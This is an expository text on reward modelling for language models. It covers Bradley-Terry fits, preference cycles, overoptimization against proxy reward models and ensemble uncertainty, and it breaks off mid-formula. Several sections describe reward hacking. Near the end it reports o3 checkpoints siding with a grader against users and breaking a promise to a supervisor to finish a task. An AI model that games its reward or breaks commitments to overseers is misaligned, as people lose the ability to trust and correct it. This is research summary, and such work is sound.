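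Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each rater sees an answer's true utility plus a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases on two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. The raters in the example violate this assumption. They have different preferences about length, so they disagree more strongly about A and C than about A and B, but the larger difference between the answers doesn't make more of them prefer the shorter one.

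### How the choice of comparisons changes the scores

The example illustrates the theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when scores can't match every preference, the best-fitting scores depend on the mix of answers compared. The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data, even when they get individual pairs wrong. In the last column of the table, the fitted scores give A a 64% chance of beating B and a 76% chance of beating C, which average to the true 70%. If C appears twice as often, A's true average is still 70%, but the same scores imply (64 + 76 + 76)/3 = 72%, so they are no longer the best fit.

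Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit minimizes the average KL divergence between people's choice probabilities and the model's, apart from a constant and a scale factor. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. A pair that nobody compared has no weight, which is why the fit to A–B and B–C can be so wrong about A and C.

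Pukdee and colleagues also show that a perfect fit may depend little on raters' preferences. If a developer draws every winning answer from one source and every losing answer independently from another, such as a good and a bad text generator, the data always satisfy the Bradley–Terry model. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio of the good generator's probability of writing it to the bad generator's. The fit has no structural discrepancy, but only because of how the developer constructed the labels.

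Uneven sampling can also concentrate the error on a few answers. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset dominated by comparisons between two answers, where the model may score those two accurately and misjudge only a third answer. They also report that about 17% of the pairs in the preference dataset UltraFeedback have tied scores, and they argue that Bradley–Terry models can't perfectly capture near-even preferences. That claim seems too strong, because a Bradley–Terry model can represent an even split exactly by giving both answers the same score. But it can't fit all the comparisons if the tied answers win at different rates against a third answer.

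### Defining the discrepancy on pairs

The migraine example involved only one pair of answers, so one reference answer was enough. With three answers, the result depends on the reference. If C is the reference, A and B both have H = 0.85, as though people were indifferent between them. If B is the reference, A has H = 0.85 and C has H = −0.85, as though 84% of people preferred A to C. No single value of H(A) is right for every comparison, so the difference H(A) − r*(A) is undefined.

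The structural discrepancy therefore has to be a function of two answers:

δ(y, y′) = H(y, y′) − [r*(y) − r*(y′)]

Here H(y, y′) is the log-odds that a rater prefers y to y′. For any set of scores, the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A add up to zero. The raters' log-odds around the same loop add up to 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, so the discrepancies always add up to 0.85. The fit to A–B and B–C puts all of it on A–C, and the fit to A–B and A–C puts it all on B–C. A fit to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair spreads it over all three. Changing the mix of labels therefore changes how the discrepancy is divided among the pairs, but not its total around the loop.

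Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build a term of this kind into the reward model itself:

log-odds of preferring y to y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

The network computes a vector v for each answer, and the matrix W makes the last term change sign when the two answers swap places. A flexible enough pair term could also absorb the score difference, the same ambiguity as in the Kennedy–O'Hagan equation. The theory behind the model resolves it with a constraint, as Plumlee did for simulators. For each answer, the pair term must average to zero over all answers. In the three-answer example, this gives scores of 0.56, 0 and −0.56, and a pair term of 0.28 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. The constraint makes the split between scores and pair term unique, but the scores still depend on which answers go into the average.

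On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, this design consistently beat the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by a small margin. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 1.23% gain with the small model Gemma-2B-it. The design did especially well on ties. The modest gain suggests that a single score loses little on that benchmark, though it could lose more on prompts where people's tastes conflict.

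### Whether the right ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because its purpose is to identify good ones, so the gaps between scores don't need to be accurate. They propose training ordinary classifiers to do this, and found them effective across more than 12,000 experimental runs. In the three-answer example, all three fits put A first, and best-of-N sampling uses only the order.

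Reinforcement learning with a penalty also uses the sizes of the gaps. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by e^(gap/β). Suppose the starting model writes A and C equally often and β is 0.5. The trained policy then chooses A over C 84% of the time with a gap of 0.85, and 97% of the time with a gap of 1.69. Both gaps give the same ranking, but the larger one nearly eliminates C, the long answer that 30% of people prefer.

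Even when every score is exactly right, maximizing the average score is a different goal from maximizing the chance of being preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a restricted policy must either always write one answer or mix two others. The mixture has the higher average score, but people prefer the single answer, though only 50.5% of the time.

The fitted order can also be wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. A beats both of the others, but with equal numbers of comparisons the Bradley–Terry scores are 0.89 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C, because B beats C so often. Best-of-N would then pick B. If the developers had compared only A with B and B with C, A would have come first. The argument that order is enough assumes that each answer has a true score and that raters deviate from it in a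 regular way, which isn't the case for these raters.

### Cycles and policies trained on pairs

Sometimes no single ranking matches the majority preferences. In another example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so they predict an even split on every pair.

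*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that scores can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle, and that with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The second result assumes that each rater ranks all the answers and that every possible ranking has some chance of occurring, but real people agree far more than that about which answers are terrible. A cycle also does no harm if it involves only answers that no competent policy would write.

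A preference model can represent cycles because it takes both answers as input and returns the probability that people prefer one to the other. With limited data, that probability can depend on how often the pair appears in the data, but with unlimited data and a flexible enough network it doesn't. Since there is no score to maximize, developers can train the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose answers no rival policy can beat more than half the time. That policy writes each answer a third of the time for the cycle, and always writes A for the raters who prefer B to C 95% of the time.

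A may still be the worse choice, because the 45% who prefer B might care much more than the 55% who prefer A, and the comparisons don't record how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, measures the effect of this missing information as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit that the trained policy delivers. Reward-based training can have very high distortion when the mix of answers in the comparisons doesn't match the starting model. Nash learning avoids this problem and guarantees the lowest possible distortion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that this guarantee still holds when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, however strong the penalty.

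Nash learning is optimal only if everyone gets the same mix of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) presents a method for training one policy that answers differently for different groups of users. The method lowered distortion for every group tested, both with human ratings of coffee and with synthetic ratings. Developers have to specify the groups in advance, and the guarantee assumes that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model.

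Developers can't always discover the groups from pairwise comparisons. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish these two populations, even though everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices.

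### Separating values from mistakes

A preference model that matched the raters' choice on every pair would remove the structural discrepancy, but it would also reproduce their mistakes. To correct those mistakes, a developer has to decide how much of a choice reflects what a person values and how much is error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine this.

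They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Any reward is compatible with that behaviour, because for every reward, some planner produces π. The proof is similar to the one for the machine, where any slope fits the data if the discrepancy is chosen to match. In the migraine example, the 73% who chose the long answer may value confidence and have chosen well, or they may value accuracy and have chosen hastily.

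Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did. A third, about as simple as the truth, reverses both the true reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of what they really want. The paper also argues informally, based on how intricate human biases are, that the true explanation is more complex than the simplest ones, but the problem of reversed values doesn't depend on that claim.

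Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about their values or about what counts as a mistake. The definition of considered judgment relies on one such assumption, that choices people make after looking up the studies are closer to their values than choices they make in a few seconds. A developer who accepts this assumption can measure the rater discrepancy G − H by collecting slower judgments, but no number of quick labels could show that the assumption is right.

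*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies how much about the reward remains unknown once the developer assumes a particular kind of rater. If the rater's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are in reward. Perfect choices show only the order of the options. If A is better than B and B is better than C, that order doesn't determine whether an even chance of A or C is better than a certain B.

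The inferred size of a reward gap therefore depends on how raters are assumed to make mistakes. If 90% of raters prefer A to B, the gap is 2.20 under the Bradley–Terry model. It is 2.83 if we also assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that 10% of answers are random. Both models fit the A–B comparisons equally well.

Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter, because two rewards that lead to the same optimal policy are interchangeable for training it. But they may not be interchangeable when the policy moves to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues show that if a reward can depend on what happens after an action, learning it from demonstrations can leave it essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different consequences from those in training.

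### When the assumed rater is slightly wrong

Every practical model of a rater is at least a little wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that even a very small error in the model can cause a large error in a reward learned from demonstrations. For any task with continuous actions and any dataset, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but for whom the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. This worst case is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset.

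Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound requires strong log-concavity, meaning the log-probability of each action curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again.

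The bound on the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards is proportional to the error in the human model, so halving that error lowers the bound on the distance itself by only about 30%. In simple grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. But Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task that violates the condition, and neural networks generally don't satisfy it with respect to their weights. The bound also assumes that the data are enough to identify one true reward, so it doesn't address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

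Developers can also look for a more accurate model of the rater. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questions the usual assumption that people comparing short clips of behaviour prefer the clip with more total reward. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, but the first has the higher total because the scrape has already lowered the second's total and the first car hasn't crashed yet.

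Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

regret = best total achievable from the start − (reward during the clip + best total achievable from the end)

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is 5 steps away. A clip that moves two steps towards the goal has a total reward of −2 and a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip that moves two steps away from the goal also has a total reward of −2, but its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The usual model predicts an even split between these clips, while the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

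In a grid-world experiment, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the usual model and led to policies that matched human interests better. Knox and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited choices based on regret, the regret model identifies a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, but the usual model doesn't guarantee this in several cases, for instance when people make no mistakes. The regret model also assumes that raters recognize the best behaviour when they see it, which is demanding.

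The two models give the same predictions when both clips start from the same point, run to the end and have predictable steps. Most language-model comparisons meet these conditions because they involve two complete answers to one prompt. The models can differ when raters compare unfinished work, such as an AI agent's first hour on two approaches to a task.

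## A gold reward model standing in for people

A reward model's errors matter more once a policy trains against it, because training changes which answers people see. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing some more strongly than others for high reward-model scores, and had paid labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, although the reward model predicted otherwise. Eventually, its scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

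Tracing this curve in detail takes many labels, because every new policy needs fresh ones and the differences between policies are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

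One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a description of a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a pothole highest, and its gold score was 0.55. Results for a single prompt are often this erratic, but the averages over many prompts are smooth.

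This experiment used only versions of GPT-3, but researchers still follow its design. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization rely on synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and slow. Even its "non-synthetic" test used GPT-4o to imitate human judges.

### The fitted curves

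Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the policy it started from. This is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_init(y|x) over the answers that the optimized policy writes. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and log 2, or 0.69, if the policy writes each of its answers twice as often as before. For best-of-N sampling it depends only on N:

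KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

That gives 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d = √KL, as the distance from the starting policy. They fitted these formulas to the rise in the gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

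Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes of curve, not from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and β fell as the proxies grew.

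More data also helped, but the coefficients followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on held-out pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. With human labellers, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

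### How selection favours positive errors

Suppose a reward model overrates as many answers as it underrates, so that its errors average zero. An answer picked at random then gets a fair score on average. The top-scoring answer does not, because a large positive error is one of the ways an answer gets to the top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the best-measured of N candidates, which for errors that average zero is:

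average overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ_N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and κ_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has one of 0.5, so h² is 0.8. The best of 10 answers has an average score of 1.72 and an average true quality of 1.38. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 3.62 and 2.90. The average overstatement grows from 0.34 to 0.72 even though the reward model is the same.

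True quality still improves in this example, because 80% of every gain in the score is real. Gao and colleagues prove the same for any independent, normally distributed error, and conclude that such errors can't explain why the gold score falls. They attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the range of the training data, where the proxy's scores no longer track the gold model's, as happens when the line fitted to short answers is applied to long ones.

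How common very large errors are also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies policies trained with a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails.

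Selection can exploit a structural discrepancy even when there is no estimation error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, then drops to zero just before the maximum dose. Suppose the benefit peaks at 1 when the dose is 95% of the maximum. With unlimited data spread evenly over all doses, the best line through the origin has a typical error of only 0.13. But because the line always rises, its highest prediction is at the maximum dose, where it predicts a benefit of 0.975 and the true benefit is zero. Fitting a second line to fresh data doesn't reveal the error, because the two lines are identical.

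Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard evaluation method, which relies on a fitted model, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

### How little ten times more data buys

Gao and colleagues did not find a law for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, proves it for a simplified setting and tests it with a larger gold model.

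In the simplified setting, every possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy can use M comparisons, and its KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the scores can be at most K. Its average gain in gold score then satisfies:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

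The limit from the data comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant answer among those compared. Let Z be that answer's lead over the average score, or zero if it has none. For any positive t,

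e^(t E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the maximum over the answers with a sum over all of them, and uses the fact that e^(tX) averages e^(t²σ²/2) when X is normal with mean zero. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

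The limit from K follows in the same way. If a new distribution has KL divergence K from an old one, a standard inequality bounds the new average of any quantity f by K + log E_old[e^f]. Setting f to t times an answer's lead gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize the right side gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). Both limits hold, so the lower one applies. Aouad and colleagues also show that well-chosen comparisons can get within a constant factor of the bound.

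The limit from the data rises slowly. Suppose, for example, that 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt and that K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Largest possible average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 4.17 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.69 |

Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by 17%, and the next tenfold increase raises it by 12%. Doubling the limit from 4.17 would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. This slow growth is compatible with estimation error shrinking as the square root of the number of labels. More labels quickly make the score of a given answer more precise, but finding a much better answer is hard because exceptionally good ones are rare.

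The formula also gives a rule for how much to optimize. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify sampling about ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then gave each proxy 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

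However, a line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy don't show whether log M or its square root fits better. For the two larger proxies, the square root predicted significantly better. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and under an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

These results support the shape of the curve more than the theory behind it. In the proof, comparisons help only with the answers that appear in them, but every answer in the test was new, so the proxies must have generalized. The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. Because the formula limits what the best possible policy could gain, it never falls, so it doesn't describe what happens when developers optimize a policy too far.

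### Which errors the experiments contain

The gap between considered judgment and a trained reward model has three parts: the rater discrepancy G − H, the structural discrepancy H − r* and the estimation error r* − r̂. In these experiments the gold model replaces the raters, so its score serves as H. The match is exact in Aouad and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, where the difference between two gold scores is the log-odds of the label.

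Varying the number of comparisons at a fixed proxy size probes estimation error, because r* doesn't change. Varying the proxy's size with the data fixed probes structural discrepancy, because a larger network can represent more of what determines the gold model's scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) makes the gold model much larger than its proxies for a similar reason, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a finite network to capture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise likens a small proxy learning from a gold model to a large proxy learning from a very large "human" reward model.

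The effect of size mixes the two errors, though. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies generally improve faster with more data, so a larger proxy can also have less estimation error on the same comparisons. To isolate the structural error, researchers would have to keep adding data at each size until the gold score levelled off. Gao and colleagues did try all combinations of size and data for best-of-N, and found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size. If that is right, a team could predict overoptimization from that loss without knowing which error it has, but it would still need to know which one to decide whether to collect more labels or train a larger model.

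These experiments leave out some structural discrepancy. A gold model gives each answer a single score, so its labels never contain the preference cycles or conflicting tastes that a single score can't reproduce. The proxies fail to match the gold model only because they are smaller or have learned different features.

These studies leave out rater discrepancy, because they define the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and give the example of labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A gold model trained on the hasty raters in the migraine example would give higher scores to extra confidence as if it were a real improvement, so a policy could become steadily more overconfident while its gold score rose. Quality as rated by considered judgment might peak much earlier than the gold score, and these studies can't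 show how much earlier.

The labellers' judgments of the Reddit summaries show that human approval can also rise and then fall under optimization. But the coefficients and the threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not apply to people. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If a proxy and a gold model make the same mistakes, the proxy will look more accurate than it would against human raters.

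### Weather doesn't respond to the model

A weather model can have large structural errors too, but those errors don't affect the storms it predicts, so its errors on past storms are a reasonable guide to its errors on the next one, as long as the climate stays similar. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this distinction to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts differ from forecasts of natural events because publishing them changes the outcome. Traffic predictions have the same problem, since drivers crowd onto a road that an app describes as clear.

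The raters' preferences can stay the same while training moves the policy towards new answers that the reward model overrates. The reward model's average error on the old answers then understates its error on the new ones.

Collecting new labels as the policy changes should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning over a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assume, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from round to round. The extra rounds reduce the loss due to β but don't improve α, so the ordinary winner's curse remains. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof that repeated retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the model, but its conditions on the loss don't generally hold for neural networks. Even when retraining converges, another model might have a lower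 loss on the data it would itself produce.

A capable policy may also respond to what it believes about the grader, the system that scores its outputs. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their laws might not hold for stronger ones. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. In an example from a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. Stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

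To measure systematically whether models follow users or the grader, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one version of the documents, for example, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code, while users prefer double ones. The other version reverses these preferences. A model that follows users writes the marks users prefer in both versions, while a model that follows the grader writes the marks the grader rewards. The documents have to give users and the grader opposite preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

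On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

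Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the change. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, so the result may not carry over to reward models trained on human preferences. If it does, a policy could target answers it predicts the reward model will overrate, instead of finding them by trial and error.

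## Reward model ensembles that share their errors

Reliable error bars on reward-model scores would let developers steer a policy away from high scores with wide bars. Developers usually estimate these error bars with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately for the same task, and treat a score as uncertain where the members disagree. But members trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model, can make the same mistake and agree on the wrong score.

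### Adding a spread to the score

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one short answer about who created Superman. An ensemble uses the average of such scores as its score and their standard deviation as its emulator uncertainty.

The median or minimum of the members' scores is meaningless unless the scores share a zero point, because two members can agree on every gap between answers and still score the same answer 3 and −3. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Helping or Herding?* and add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which centres every member's scores near zero.

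Training many full models is expensive, so developers often let the members share most of a network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four designs:

- several small scoring networks, called heads, on top of one frozen language model
- several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust every layer of the language model
- one network that scores each answer repeatedly while random parts of its last layer are switched off (Monte Carlo dropout)
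- one linear head with a probability distribution over its weights

The last design uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the unknown distribution of the weights with a normal distribution centred on the fitted values. Let z be the list of numbers that the language model computes for a prompt and answer, and let d be the difference between these lists for the two answers in a training pair. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* uses, the spread of a score is:

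spread = √(zᵀ A⁻¹ z), where A = λI + Σ d dᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, and λ sets how narrow the distribution is before training. Suppose z is a single number, λ is 1, and the two answers in each pair differ by 1. With 99 pairs, A is 100, so an answer with z = 1 has a spread of 0.1 and a more unusual one with z = 10 has a spread of 1. With 9,999 pairs, both spreads are ten times smaller.

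The raters' choices don't appear in this formula, just as the outputs of the runs don't appear in the variance of a Gaussian process emulator, so the spread would be the same if every rater had chosen the worse answer.

### What RewardUQ measured

*RewardUQ* puts an interval around each score and calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. If a is the share of all predictions that are correct, the score is:

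(confident and correct) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs, confidently right on 60% and confidently wrong on 5%. Its ranking score is 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57. A second measure penalizes the model when people prefer one answer to the other more often than the highest plausible probability implied by the intervals. Very wide intervals would always pass this check, so it is useful only alongside the ranking score.

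*RewardUQ* tuned each method on about 62,000 comparisons, repeated the training on two other datasets and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark. The starting models were either general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The size and earlier training of the starting model mattered most, and the two methods that keep the language model frozen improved a lot when they started from a Skywork model. The linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on one dataset. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

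These tests used fixed pairs of answers, and the study trained no policies against the scores, so the results don't show whether the spread widens on the unusual answers that optimization produces. The advice to start from a well-trained reward model may also have a drawback, because every member then inherits that model's mistakes.

### Twenty-five reward models from five pretrainings

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes a discouraging early result from Gleave and Irving (2022), who trained ensembles of language reward models on random resamples of the data. The members' disagreement was only weakly related to their error, and asking people to label the answers with the most disagreement worked no better than picking answers at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained language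 model.

Coste and colleagues were more positive about ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a gold model in place of people and compared three ways to combine scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two, which are more cautious, substantially reduced overoptimization, particularly when some labels were wrong.

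Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test whether pretraining was the problem. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models had almost the same accuracy, with an average of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

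Ensembles of five reward models did better when the members came from different pretrainings. With the largest models, the summary selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time on average. Five models from one pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five from different pretrainings raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences. A second judge, PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on those preferences, rated answers as worse after reinforcement learning in more cases than the first judge did. The first judge probably shared some errors with the models it was evaluating.

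Even the most diverse ensembles shared errors. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Ensembles give good uncertainty estimates near the training data, but far from it their members can all make similar errors. For example, five versions of the earlier straight-line scorer, each fitted to answers of up to 400 words, might have slopes between 0.55 and 0.58 per hundred words. At 2,000 words, their scores range only from 11.0 to 11.6, which looks precise, but the raters' judgment is 6.5.

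### Shared and member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab turn this problem into a formula. They split each member's score into the answer's true quality, an offset that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and an error that varies between answers. The offset doesn't affect which answer wins. In the simplest case, the error of member j is

e_j = c + u_j

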